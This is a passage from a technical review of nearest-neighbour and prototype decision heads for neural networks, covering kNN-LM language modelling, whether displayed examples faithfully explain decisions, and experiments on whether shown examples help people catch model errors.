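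*DINOv3* (2025) reports that the training data also affects the gap between a vote and a linear probe. It compares shortened training runs on four collections of images. With the final mixture, the vote scored 84.6% and the linear probe 87.2%. With unfiltered web images, the scores were 80.1% and 84.8%. Selecting web images by clustering raised the linear probe's score to 85.4% but lowered the vote's to 79.4%.

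Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues saw a similar reversal. One way of adding layers during training raised a large masked autoencoder's linear probe score from 66.3% to 68.1% but lowered its neighbour score from 36.6% to 34.6%. An operator who updates the encoder because its linear probe score improved could therefore make a neighbour head worse, so it makes sense to test the head that will be used.

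### Matched results on medical images

Huang and colleagues tested several heads on the same frozen encoder, a medium-sized DINOv3. The PNP and PIP-Net heads compare parts of an image with learned prototypes. An attentive probe learns which image patches to emphasise, then applies a linear rule. The scores are balanced accuracy, which weights every class equally, except for chest X-rays, where they are AUROC × 100.

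| Task | Linear probe | Attentive probe | PNP | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 71.1 | 76.4 | 73.8 | 69.6 |
| Blood cells | 96.6 | 98.3 | 97.9 | 97.9 |
| Unstained white blood cells | 62.5 | 68.5 | 67.7 | 68.9 |
| Bone-marrow cells | 59.4 | 70.1 | 71.4 | 66.5 |
| Chest X-rays | 75.2 | 79.2 | 61.0 | 75.2 |

A fair test of decision heads has to match the vectors each head receives as well as the encoder that produces them. PNP, a prototype head, beats the linear probe on four tasks, including by 12 points on bone-marrow cells, but the prototype heads read all the patch vectors and the linear probe does not. The attentive probe also reads the patch vectors, and it beats the prototype heads in eight of ten comparisons.

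PNP averaged 77.7 over the four tasks other than chest X-rays, compared with 78.3 for the attentive probe and 75.7 for PIP-Net. Its poor result on X-rays is probably due to its design, which assumes one class per image. An X-ray can show several findings or none, so the researchers had to adapt the design.

DDxBasis, the researchers' own head, scored 86.1 on skin lesions and beat every other head in the table on all five tasks. It reads all 12 layers of the encoder and adds up the evidence from 144 learned concepts. A head can evidently be both easier to break down and more accurate than a linear probe if it uses more of what the encoder computes. However, DDxBasis has no case library, so there are no stored labels for someone to correct.

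Huang and colleagues did not test a plain neighbour vote. They had no patient identifiers for the two stained-cell tasks and split the data by image, so cells from one patient could appear in both the training and test sets. A neighbour vote tested on this split might therefore score higher than it would on new patients.

### Choosing the next word

A language model's usual head turns a vector for the text so far into a probability for every possible next token. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, added a neighbour vote to this head and called the result kNN-LM. They ran a trained model once over a collection of text and, for every position, stored the vector for the preceding text with the word that came next.

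To predict a new word, the system finds the stored vectors nearest to the current one. Each neighbour votes for the word that followed it, with the same squared-distance weights that Card and colleagues used, and p_kNN(w) is the share of the total weight that falls on word w. The system mixes this share with the model's own probability:

p(w) = λ p_kNN(w) + (1 − λ) p_LM(w)

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the system would be a full head swap, but any word missing from the neighbours would have zero probability. In practice researchers use lower values, so kNN-LM is a partial swap.

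The value of λ limits how far a stored example can change the output. Suppose every neighbour votes for word B while the original head prefers word A. B wins only if

p_LM(A) − p_LM(B) < λ / (1 − λ)

With λ = 0.25, the right-hand side is one third. If the model gives A 50% and B 30%, a unanimous vote for B changes the answer from A to B. If the model gives A 80% and B 10%, the same vote leaves the answer at A. Above λ = 0.5, a unanimous vote always wins. Near-unanimous votes are common, at least with some models. *Memory Decoder* (2025) found that neighbours retrieved with GPT-2 Large put an average of 93.5% of their weight on a single token.

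Khandelwal and colleagues measured perplexity, which reflects how much probability a model gives to the words that follow in a test text. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

| Model's training text | Library | Test text | Model alone | With neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 103 million tokens | the same text | Wikipedia | 18.65 | 16.12 |
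| Books | the same text | Books | 11.89 | 10.89 |
| Wikipedia, 100 million tokens | Wikipedia, 3 billion tokens | Wikipedia | 19.59 | 13.73 |
| Wikipedia, 3 billion tokens | Books | Books | 34.84 | 20.47 |

In the third row, looking up the extra text worked better than training on it, as a model trained on all 3 billion tokens scored 15.17. In the last row, the library helped a model trained on Wikipedia handle books, but a model trained on books still did much better, at 11.89. The best λ was 0.25 when the library matched the training text and 0.65 when it came from a new domain.

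The library behind these gains takes up a lot of storage and is hard to inspect. The 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text take up about half a gigabyte, but *MLP Memory* (2025) puts the library at nearly 500 gigabytes even for the small version of GPT-2. It proposes training a network to imitate the neighbour search, but an overseer would then have weights instead of entries to look up or delete. Khandelwal and colleagues retrieved 1,024 neighbours per token, so a 500-token answer would involve about half a million. They found that eight per token were enough to beat the previous best result, and a person could more realistically check that many.

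*KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) found that using retrieved neighbours did not improve generated text, and could make it worse, even when it reduced perplexity. A perplexity test supplies the real preceding text at every step. But when a model generates its own text, each word it produces becomes part of the next search query, so one bad retrieval can lead to others.

### Losses on reasoning tasks

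Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, tested kNN-LM on three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used a general library of 610 million tokens from Wikipedia, news and reviews, and a mathematics library of 200 million tokens from textbooks. Each library reduced perplexity on its own kind of text and increased it on the other. For Llama 2, the general library improved perplexity on Wikipedia from 10.63 to 9.74, while the mathematics library worsened it to 11.33.

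The table gives some of the task scores with the general library. The first two tasks mostly require recognising a pattern, and the other three require knowledge or several steps of reasoning.

| Task | Llama 2 alone | With neighbours | Llama 3 alone | With neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer reviews: positive or negative | 74.6 | 77.0 | 79.1 | 80.5 |
| Whether one text implies another (RTE) | 66.1 | 66.4 | 70.8 | 61.4 |
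| Science questions (OpenbookQA) | 57.0 | 56.2 | 55.8 | 53.8 |
| Questions that combine facts (HotpotQA) | 22.7 | 22.5 | 25.1 | 24.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 14.8 | 12.1 | 45.7 | 44.3 |

On 11 reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, the general library lowered the score in 27 of 33 comparisons, usually by less than a point and never by more than 3.5. On recognition tasks, Geng and colleagues found that the general library raised about half of the scores and lowered more than a third, though they describe these tasks as a strength of kNN-LM.

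Two of their examples show what goes wrong. When asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK, the model correctly answered Tesco on its own. With neighbours it answered Asda, because the library contained a similar phrase, "supermarket giant", followed by that name. When asked to count three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets, the model answered 11 on its own but 10 with neighbours. Those neighbours came from mathematical texts where a number followed, such as a passage about scheduling tasks. A neighbour vote can find a word that fits the sentence, but the right number depends on a calculation that no stored passage contains.

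The researchers checked two simpler explanations. They first looked for a better λ on OpenbookQA and HotpotQA, but the best value was close to zero, and at zero the model doesn't use the neighbours at all. They then built libraries that included the test questions and made sure the correct answer was always among the neighbours. Accuracy rose from 55.8% to 95.6% on OpenbookQA but only from 25.1% to 49.9% on HotpotQA, so better retrieval would help a lot but would not remove every error.

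*kNNProxy* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, reviews newer studies and reports that the perplexity gains are concentrated on common tokens. Khandelwal and colleagues had thought that neighbours helped most with rare patterns such as names and facts. If the newer finding is right, a library is a less promising way to correct a model's rare factual mistakes than the early results suggested. Current language models are much stronger than those Geng and colleagues tested, so the size of the losses may have changed.

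### Estimating the loss before a swap

A developer can check how well an encoder separates the classes before building anything new. For each example in the library, the developer finds the nearest other example and records whether the labels match. A low match rate for a class is a sign that a vote will do poorly on that class, even if a linear head does well. In that case, a different encoder may help more than a different voting rule. For the bird photographs, Jia and colleagues got about 64% accuracy from a vote with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 86% with one trained on labelled photographs of plants and animals.

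The size of the library matters less than whether it has examples near the inputs the system will receive. The bone-marrow collection has 171,374 images, but its rarest class has 8 and its most common has 29,424. With 70% of the images in the library, the rarest class would have about six entries, so it could get at most about six of 20 votes. This would barely affect overall accuracy. Gaps can also involve features other than class, such as length. In Ronchetti's audit, a library of short prompts worked poorly on long ones.

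A task's name is not a reliable guide to whether a vote can do it. Sorting photographs or screening prompts by topic is mostly recognition, and a vote can often do it with little loss. In Ronchetti's tests, a vote on a language model's vectors also judged almost perfectly whether an answer agreed with a passage when the inputs were short, although that task sounds like reasoning. The language model had apparently done the comparison already, and its vectors grouped the inputs by the result. A neighbour head depends on the encoder to finish this reasoning, because it cannot carry out missing steps itself.

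## Inspectability: whether the examples shown are the reasons for the decision

The argument that example-based heads make decisions easier to inspect has three premises:

1. The head computes its decision from the examples it displays.
2. A person can see why those examples count as similar to the input.
3. Seeing this helps the person notice wrong decisions.

An explanation that meets the first premise is faithful, meaning that it names what determined the output. A faithful explanation can still be useless if nobody can see why the examples are relevant. Researchers can test the first two premises on the system itself, but they need experiments with people to find out whether people notice more mistakes.

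### Neighbours beside the old head

When a model keeps its softmax head, the neighbouring training examples shown beside a decision are not used to make it. They are used if the head is replaced with one that classifies by nearest neighbours. Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Wrapper Boxes*, made this replacement in language models trained to detect toxic statements or to judge whether one sentence implies another. They point out that the neighbours explain only the new head's decisions, because the original network's decisions may differ.

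Two methods can have similar accuracy and still disagree on many statements. With the DeBERTa encoder, the original head labelled 82.8% of statements correctly and the neighbour vote 83.7%. But the original head caught 73.9% of the toxic statements and the vote only 68.3%. Of the statements the original head flagged, 70.5% were toxic, compared with 75.5% for the vote. These rates imply that the original head flagged about 32% of all statements and the vote about 27%, so they disagreed on at least 4%. If a developer had kept the original head and shown the neighbours beside its decisions, the neighbours would have supported the opposite answer on all of those statements. A reviewer might find that a useful warning, but the neighbours could not show why the original head decided as it did.

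### Displays that leave out part of the decision

Even after a swap, the display is fully faithful only if it includes every stored message that voted. Suppose 15 messages vote, nine for "harmful" and six for "allowed", and the screen shows the closest five, three of which are "allowed". The display then contradicts the decision. For such cases, Su and colleagues suggest showing the nearest examples whose majority label matches the decision. This would look more consistent, but it would hide that most of the closest messages had the opposite label, which a reviewer would want to know.

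The alternative is to let only a few examples vote and show all of them, which usually reduces accuracy somewhat. *In-Context Learning of Soft Nearest Neighbor Classifiers for Intelligible Tabular Machine Learning* (Koshil, Feurer and Eggensperger, 2025) describes a model trained to classify rows of a table by a weighted vote of stored rows. Across 30 datasets, its average AUROC was 0.880 when every stored row voted, 0.861 with the top ten, 0.846 with the top five and 0.775 with one.

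Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Inspectable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Learning*, measure how many examples effectively share a decision. If w_i is the share of the vote that goes to example i, the effective number is

exp(−Σ_i w_i log w_i)

The effective number of votes is five when five examples vote equally, but about 2.6 when four examples have shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. On 55 datasets, an equal vote among five neighbours was 81.3% accurate. Tuning k on each dataset raised this to 82.8%, but the effective number then averaged 12% of the training set, or about 1,200 examples in a library of 10,000. For many uses, losing 1.5 points of accuracy would be acceptable if someone could then read all the examples behind a decision. Both of these models train the encoder to suit the head, so the figures are only a rough guide to the effect of replacing the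 head at deployment.

They also show that examples missing from the display can affect a decision through the encoder. The network reads the whole labelled library before it produces the vector for a new row, so an example outside the nearest five can change the decision by changing that vector. An encoder that processes each input separately doesn't have this problem at deployment, although its training examples did shape its weights.

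Hidden weights are also a problem, as in the earlier case of five messages where the decision depended on the temperature. The problem is worse if a network sets the weights freely. Miftachov and colleagues note that if the model encodes new inputs and stored examples differently, closeness between them has no geometric meaning, and even an exact copy of the input might get little weight. They encode both the same way, which also slightly improved accuracy.

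Voting at several layers increases the number of examples behind each decision. *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) applies Papernot and McDaniel's method to text, with 75 neighbours at each layer. In one of its networks, five layers vote, so each input sentence gets 375 votes. The stored labels are the network's own predictions for the training examples, so a neighbour marked "positive" may have been labelled negative by a person.

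### The objection that a linear head also adds up examples

Schlegel and colleagues' identity invites an objection: if an ordinary linear head already adds up training examples, the swap may be unnecessary. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, proved a related result, with one term for each training example instead of one for each training step. It applies to a head without offsets whose training includes a penalty of λ times the sum of its squared weights. When training has fully settled, the pull of the examples on the weights exactly balances the pull of the penalty. With the usual softmax training objective, this means

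2λ w_c = (1/n) Σ_i (y_ic − p_ic) z_i

where n is the number of training examples, z_i is the vector of example i, p_ic is the probability the head gives it for class c, and y_ic is 1 if its label is c and 0 otherwise. Solving for w_c and multiplying by a new input's vector z gives

s_c = Σ_i α_ic (z_i · z), where α_ic = (y_ic − p_ic) / (2λn)

Each term is one example's contribution to the score, and Yeh and colleagues call the examples with the largest contributions representer points. Examples of class c have positive coefficients and all others have negative ones.

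Many existing heads do not meet the conditions, but an engineer can refit the last layer with the penalty to reproduce the old head's outputs. On CIFAR-10 this took less than a minute, and the new outputs correlated almost perfectly with the old ones. The sum can also be informative: when a network classified an antelope as a deer, the examples that counted most against "antelope" included pictures that showed an antelope with another animal and were labelled as the other animal.

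The objection is therefore right that a neighbour head is not the only head that computes its decisions from examples, but a neighbour head still has the advantage of summing over fewer of them. For CIFAR-10, the linear head's score for each class is a sum of 50,000 terms, and the largest five do not account for the whole score, whereas a vote with k set to five is computed from just five examples.

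The coefficients are also harder to interpret than votes. An example whose correct label the head predicts with 99% probability has a coefficient proportional to 0.01, while one at 50% has a coefficient fifty times as large. The sum therefore tends to emphasise examples that the head fits poorly, which helps to find labelling errors but may not show what is typical of a class. Deleting an example changes the fitted weights and therefore every other coefficient, so the engineer has to refit the head to learn the exact effect.

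Most of this advantage disappears if every example in the library votes, as in Card and colleagues' model. The votes still have simple positive weights, but their sum has as many terms as the linear head's. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that representer points depend only on the final layer's representation. A neighbour vote on the same representation has this limitation too, since neither method explains why the encoder placed two inputs close together.

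### Similarity according to the encoder

The distance formula is simple, but the vectors come from the part of the network that nobody can read. How much the examples reveal to a person depends on the type of data. With a table, the person can at least compare columns. Miftachov and colleagues describe a patient whom their model wrongly labelled diabetic. The patient's glucose reading was 194, and the three neighbours, all diabetic, had readings of 190, 197 and 195. A doctor can see that the match was probably based on glucose, but also that the patient is 67 while two of the neighbours are 39 and 55, which may be a reason to doubt the match.

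One patient's neighbours can't show which columns the encoder relied on, because they might share a value by chance. Averages over many patients are better evidence. Among 154 test patients, the distance in glucose to the neighbours found with the encoder was 0.59 times their average distance across all columns, compared with 1.21 times for a vote on the raw data. For insulin, the ratio was 1.11 with the encoder and 0.71 on the raw data. A developer could give users this kind of summary along with the examples.

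Images and sentences have no columns to compare. In the forest-trail study, a person could see that a path had been wrongly matched to rock walls, but could only guess that texture and colour had caused the match. Text can be even harder to inspect. Wallace and colleagues report that they did not find human-interpretable neighbours for film reviews or sentence pairs.

### When each class is a tight cluster

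Neighbours are least informative when the encoder gives every example of a class nearly the same vector. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that ordinary training tends towards this. They studied three network designs on seven image datasets and continued training after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. Four things happened together, which they call neural collapse:

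- The vectors within each class moved towards the class average.
- The class averages became equally long and equally far apart.
- The linear head's weight vectors became proportional to the class averages, measured from their common centre.
- The head's decisions became the same as choosing the nearest class average.

If the collapse were complete, every stored example of class c would lie exactly at the average μ_c. A new input z would then be equally far from all of them:

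‖z − z_i‖ = ‖z − μ_c‖ for every example i of class c

All the examples in the nearest class would be equally near, so the search would choose among them arbitrarily. If the class had at least k examples, the vote would be unanimous. A doctor who asked why the software called a mole suspicious would see three suspicious moles, but any other three suspicious moles in the library would have served equally well. The display would be perfectly faithful, but the doctor would learn nothing from it beyond the label. It wouldn't show which other diagnosis was generally closest, because every pair of classes would be equally far apart.

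Practical networks typically do not reach exact neural collapse, according to *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed, 2022). *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists equal class sizes and consistent labels among the conditions for it, and many case libraries have neither. Collapse also affects training data more than new data, according to *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022). A case library often consists of the encoder's own training examples, so it could be tightly clustered while new inputs are still spread out. The distance from an input to the cluster might then be informative even though the choice of neighbours within the cluster is not.

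Su and colleagues' results suggest that partial clustering is enough to cause the problem. When they replaced the whole library with one cluster centre per label, accuracy on toxic statements fell by less than one percentage point with each of three encoders. They also deleted the nearest supporting examples until a neighbour vote gave a different answer, which took a median of 211 deletions for toxic statements and 77.5 for sentence pairs. In at least half of these cases, deleting five displayed examples would not have changed the answer, because others with the same label would have taken their place.

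Accuracy and inspection conflict here because training on class labels, which helped neighbour votes in Jia and colleagues' comparison, also tightens the clusters. Before choosing an encoder, a developer can compare the spread of vectors within classes with the spread between them. If the classes have almost no internal spread, the developer could take vectors from an earlier layer or from an encoder trained without those labels. The neighbours might then share more than a label with the input, but the vote would probably be less accurate.

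### Replacing prototypes with random ones

Tests that change the prototypes can show whether their content contributes to a decision. *What Do Scan-Derived Class Prototypes Add?* (Tao, Won and Choi, 2026) studied a system that recognises objects from photographs, using a frozen image encoder to turn each photograph into a vector. One part of the system compares this vector with the average image vector for each object. The other passes it through a small trained network and compares the output with each object's fixed prototype, a list of 45 numbers describing its scanned shape. The system adds the two scores.

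In one test, the researchers replaced the real shape prototypes with random ones. In another, they shuffled the real prototypes so that each object had another object's shape. They retrained the small network each time. The table shows accuracy with DINOv2 as the encoder. T-LESS contains plain industrial parts, HOPE contains household objects, and FGIP is the researchers' own set of gears, nuts and screws.

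| Objects | Image averages only | With real shapes | With random shapes | With shuffled shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-LESS | 56.0% | 59.1% | 58.8% | 58.6% |
| HOPE | 39.9% | 42.1% | 42.4% | 42.3% |
| FGIP | 80.3% | 86.0% | 86.8% | 87.3% |

The shape branch helped about as much with the wrong shapes as with the right ones. Across two encoders, the real prototypes were never more than one point better than either control, and in one case they were 2.8 points worse. The small network had evidently learned to turn each object's photographs into whatever code the prototype supplied. If a screen displayed "matches the scanned shape of screw B", it would refer to a number the system used, but the shape itself would not be a reason for the decision.

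This result does not extend to prototypes that the head compares directly with the encoder's vectors. When Tao and colleagues shuffled the average image vectors, accuracy on T-LESS fell from 56.0% to 1.3%. The drop was almost inevitable, since shuffling gives every prototype the wrong label, but it confirms that these decisions depend on which prototype belongs to which object. The content of the prototypes can still matter when a layer is trained. In another published system, which trains the whole network towards prototypes based on the meanings of class names, accuracy was 57.1% with the correct assignment and 50.0% with shuffled ones. The risk is therefore specific to designs that train a layer between the encoder and the prototypes, and a developer can check for it by shuffling the prototypes and retraining.

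### What part prototypes respond to

A person looking at ProtoPNet's displays may conclude that the network matched two birds because their heads look alike. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested whether patches that the network scores as similar also look similar to people, and vice versa.

The first test used correctly classified bird photographs with added noise too faint for a person to see. The noise was designed to make a prototype match a different part of the image. In one case, a prototype of a bird's head matched the bird's stomach more strongly than it had matched the head before the noise was added, and the network still named the species correctly. On 200 photographs, the noise moved at least one of the five strongest matches in 99.5% of cases with one encoder and 93.0% with another.

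Someone has to design such noise, so the second test is more relevant to ordinary use. The researchers compressed the training images of half the species as low-quality JPEG files, a change people barely notice. The networks were 80–82% accurate on test images with the same pattern of compression but only 45–50% accurate on the original images, because they had learned to use compression as a clue to the species. The displays still showed wings and heads, so a user could not have discovered this clue from them. A hospital that collects scans of healthy and sick patients from different machines could have the same problem, and mismatches are harder to spot in a scan than in a picture of a bird.

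Both problems have partial remedies. Training on deliberately altered images cut the success rate of the first attack to 34.0% and 27.0%, but also lowered accuracy by about 20 points. Compressing training images at random, regardless of species, worked much better against the second problem and restored accuracy on the original images to 76–78%. Hoffmann and colleagues call for caution but do not dispute that prototypes are generally useful.

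Later work has focused on where in the image prototypes match. Lin and Wright penalise matches in the background and score the prototypes against hand-marked body parts. Their coverage score combines the share of prototypes that land on a marked part with the share of parts that at least one prototype captures. Their diversity score falls when prototypes overlap or crowd onto a few parts. Their method raised coverage from ProtoPNet's 0.443 to 0.596, diversity from 0.152 to 0.427 and accuracy from 76.1% to 81.7%. PixPNet, an earlier fix that ties prototypes to particular pixels, had slightly higher diversity (0.450) but much lower coverage (0.250).

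These repairs make it easier to name the part in a display, but they can't show which property of the part matters. A prototype could sit exactly on the wing and still respond to compression in that area. A more direct check is to make changes that should not matter, such as compressing the image or altering the lighting, and see whether the neighbours or the matched prototypes change. This check also works with a frozen encoder.

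### Finding the words that matter

Wallace and colleagues use a similar idea to find out which words in a text bring it close to a class. They first calculate conformity, the share of neighbours across all layers whose label matches the prediction. They then remove one word at a time:

importance of a word = conformity of the full text − conformity without the word

If removing the word "brilliant" reduces the number of neighbours that agree with the prediction from 300 to 150 out of 375, that word has an importance of 0.40. Replacing the softmax with neighbours changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points on the five single-sentence tasks.

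In film reviews averaging 20 words, neighbour agreement highlighted 3.65 words on average, compared with 5.79 for the same procedure using softmax confidence. It was also more sensitive to context. The researchers put "terribly" in front of words of praise in 66 positive reviews and ranked the words in each review, with 1 being the most negative. The average rank of "terribly" was 1.68 with softmax confidence and 7.9 with neighbour agreement.

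The scores also exposed shortcuts. In a dataset of sentence pairs, people who wrote contradictions had often used words such as "nobody" and "sleeping", so a network can guess the label without comparing the sentences. Neighbour agreement and softmax confidence both ranked "nobody" as the most important word every time it appeared in a contradiction. The average rank of "no" was 2.53 with neighbour agreement and 5.74 with softmax confidence, so a reviewer using neighbour agreement would have been more likely to notice that shortcut.

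The method can miss evidence that a text repeats. If a review praises a film in four ways, removing one of them barely changes the neighbours, so the method may not give any word a high score. The researchers also judged most of the highlights themselves. Because the score measures agreement on the label, it helps explain why a text resembles a class, but not why the encoder placed it near a particular stored example.

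## Whether people catch more errors when shown examples

People can see the true reasons for a decision, and understand why the examples resemble the input, and still not notice that the decision is wrong. In the test that came closest to an actual head swap, people who saw the nearest neighbours rejected fewer wrong decisions than people who saw only a label and a confidence score. In a later experiment, people who saw examples from competing classes rejected more wrong decisions, but also more correct ones.

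### Measuring error detection

An overseer needs to know how often people reject wrong decisions and how often they accept right ones. Accepting a wrong decision is called over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is called under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance, lists both alongside looser measures such as how often people agree with the AI. Agreement rises whether people accept more right decisions or more wrong ones, so it can't show that oversight has improved.

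Total accuracy can mislead too. Suppose a model makes 1,000 decisions and 900 of them are right. These numbers are invented:

| | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions accepted, of 900 | 810 | 873 |
| Wrong decisions rejected, of 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Judged correctly in total | 86.0% | 89.3% |
| Errors that get through | 50 | 80 |

Showing reviewers examples raises their total accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, but they also miss 30 more errors. A reviewer who accepted every decision would be 90.0% accurate, more accurate than reviewers were with or without examples.

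A useful check is the acceptance gap, the share of right decisions that people accept minus the share of wrong decisions they accept. The gap is zero for anyone who ignores the evidence. A high rejection rate is not enough, because someone who rejects half of all decisions at random will catch half of the errors. In the table, the acceptance gap falls from 40 points to 17.

All of these figures depend on knowing which decisions were wrong. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 people labelled medical images with AI help. Over-reliance occurred in 15.6% of trials when judged against the original labels, and in 7.8% when judged against an independent radiologist standard that was applied only to the 27 unambiguous images. The published counts imply that corrected labels account for a little under half of the drop and the exclusion of ambiguous images for the rest.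 The type of error also changed, as every remaining case was a person wrongly agreeing with the AI that an image showed no disease.

### Neighbours from a swapped head

*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) compared a linear head with a vote among the 20 nearest neighbours, both using the same ResNet-50 features. On photographs of 200 bird species, the heads were almost equally accurate, at 85.8% and 85.5%. About 60 people per method, recruited online, each judged 30 photographs, roughly half of them classified correctly. They saw the photograph, the predicted species and a confidence score, then said whether the prediction was right. The neighbour group also saw up to five of the 20 neighbour images, all from the predicted species.

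Two other groups judged a classifier that re-ranks the 50 nearest images by how well five small patches match the input, then takes a vote among the top 20. One of these groups saw boxes around the matching patches.

| What people saw besides the label and confidence | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No neighbours | 89.9% | 41.2% | 31 points |
| Nearest neighbours | 96.3% | 33.2% | 30 points |
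| Re-ranked neighbours, no boxes | 92.7% | 38.8% | 31 points |
| Re-ranked neighbours with boxes | 86.0% | 53.5% | 39 points |

The 96.3% and both rates in the third row follow from the published accuracy and rejection rates, assuming equal numbers of right and wrong labels.

Showing people the nearest neighbours barely changed the acceptance gap, but it made them more willing to accept any label, right or wrong. If people behaved the same way at the heads' actual accuracy, they would accept about 97 wrong labels per 1,000 photographs with the neighbour vote and 83 with the linear head. They would still make more correct judgements in total with the neighbour vote (871 versus 830), as in the invented example.

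Showing the boxes probably caused the rise from about 39% to 53% of errors rejected, because both re-ranking groups judged the same classifier. The comparison between the first two rows is less reliable, because each group judged a different classifier's mistakes and some mistakes may be easier to spot.

On ImageNet, where most people already know the categories, people who saw neighbours did worse. They judged 75.8% of labels correctly, compared with 81.6% for people who didn't see them. The published rates imply that they also rejected fewer errors, about 56% compared with about 71%. The boxes made no significant difference on ImageNet.

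### Why a close match makes a wrong label plausible

A nearest-neighbour search picks images that resemble the input, whether or not the label is right. An encoder often puts a bird in the wrong species because the bird looks like that species. Showing the closest matches from that species then presents the same resemblance as evidence for the label. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, two of their classifiers labelled a bird of the genus Sayornis as an olive-sided flycatcher. All four people who saw the nearest neighbours accepted the label, while all three who saw the re-ranked images with boxes rejected it. The nearest neighbours also varied less than the re-ranked images, so people had fewer differences to notice.

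The design of the bird experiment supports this explanation. Every group, including the one shown no neighbours, saw six representative photographs of the predicted species before each judgement. The neighbour group therefore differed mainly in seeing extra photographs chosen for their resemblance to the input.

Some arithmetic shows how little such a match can prove. Suppose the neighbours look convincing for 95% of right decisions and 80% of wrong ones, and the model is right 90% of the time. After seeing convincing neighbours, a reviewer should believe that the decision is right with probability

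(0.90 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.80) = 0.914

That is only 1.4 points more than before looking. A larger library may make the problem worse, since a look-alike is easier to find when each class has more images.

### Examples from competing classes

Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, tested a remedy on the same bird photographs. Each person judged whether the predicted labels for 30 photographs were right. One group of 33 people saw five images of the predicted species, and another group of 27 saw one image of each of the five most likely species.

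| Images shown | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five from the predicted species | 91.0% | 22.3% | 13 points |
| One from each of five species | 79.8% | 49.3% | 29 points |

People who saw competing species caught more than twice as many errors as people who didn't. They were also more sceptical in general, but the gap between how often they rejected wrong labels and how often they rejected right ones was wider, which shows that they had become better at telling the two apart.

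The extra scepticism also leads people to reject more correct labels. The model was 88.6% accurate, so it would mislabel about 114 of 1,000 ordinary photographs. At the rates in the table, competing examples would help people catch 31 more of those errors, but people would also reject about 99 more correct labels. That is about three needless rejections for each extra error caught, which would be worthwhile where errors are dangerous and labels are easy to recheck.

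The original classifier's accuracy is also a guide to how many classes to show. The right species was its first choice for 85.9% of photographs, among its top two for 93.1%, and among its top five for 97.5%. The runner-up was therefore the right species in about half of the errors, and the top five included the right species in 82% of them. Showing the nearest example from the runner-up class is a sensible minimum, since it adds only one picture.

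The example shown for the runner-up class has to be a close match to the case. *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways to present a choice between classes. Neutral support shows the nearest example from each class and leaves out the model's prediction. Persuasive support shows the nearest example from the predicted class and the furthest from the other, which pushes people towards the prediction. A developer who picks a poor match for the runner-up would create a persuasive display, perhaps without meaning to.

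Competing examples also help only if people see the similarities the encoder uses. Liu and colleagues collected judgements about which of two images looked more like a third, then trained an encoder on both these judgements and the class labels. With examples selected by this encoder, people without medical training identified pneumonia in chest X-rays with 79.1% accuracy, 15.3 percentage points higher than with examples selected by an encoder trained on labels alone. Someone doing a head swap cannot retrain the encoder but could collect such judgements to choose between existing encoders.

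### Choosing typical examples

In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) kept every example in the predicted class but changed the method of choosing examples. They asked 98 people to judge a network's readings of handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script unfamiliar to them. Each person judged 36 readings, half of them wrong, with three examples beside each digit.

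One group saw ordinary nearest neighbours of the input. The other saw examples close to a typical image of the predicted digit, with distance measured only in the regions that mattered most for recognising that digit. The formula for scoring these examples does not use the input. If the network reads an odd-looking 4 as a 5, the second group sees ordinary 5s and can notice the mismatch, whereas a nearest-neighbour search would tend to find the 5s that look most like the odd 4.

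On a correctness scale from 1 to 5, people who saw typical examples gave wrong readings lower scores than the other group did (2.49 against 2.83) and right readings almost the same score (4.33 against 4.35). They judged 70% of readings correctly, compared with 65% in the other group, and took 12.9 seconds per digit instead of 15.7. The effect is modest, but unlike with competing bird species, it did not come with more doubt about correct answers.

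The two groups did not differ significantly in how helpful they found the examples or how much they trusted the system, so a developer who relied on user ratings would have missed the improvement.

### Prototype displays

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. ProtoTree sorts an image through a series of yes-or-no comparisons with prototypes. Each study had 50 participants, who couldn't see the species names and so had to rely on the explanations. People believed 73.2% of ProtoPNet's right predictions and 53.6% of its wrong ones, a gap of about 20 points. For ProtoTree the figures were 66.0% and 62.8%, so its explanations hardly helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones. The gap was also small, about 5 points, when people saw a heat map of the image areas that influenced an ordinary network's predictions.

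In another test, people saw explanations for four possible species and chose the one they thought was right. For images that the network had classified correctly, they chose the right species 71.2% of the time with the heat map, compared with 54.5% for ProtoPNet and 33.8% for ProtoTree, which both use prototypes. Guessing would give 25%. The best format therefore depends on whether people are checking one answer or comparing several.

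People's ratings of how well a prototype matched the image barely correlated with ProtoTree's own scores (0.06). On average, participants still preferred a model with explanations unless one without them was at least 6.2 points more accurate for a low-risk task, or 10.9 points for a high-risk one.

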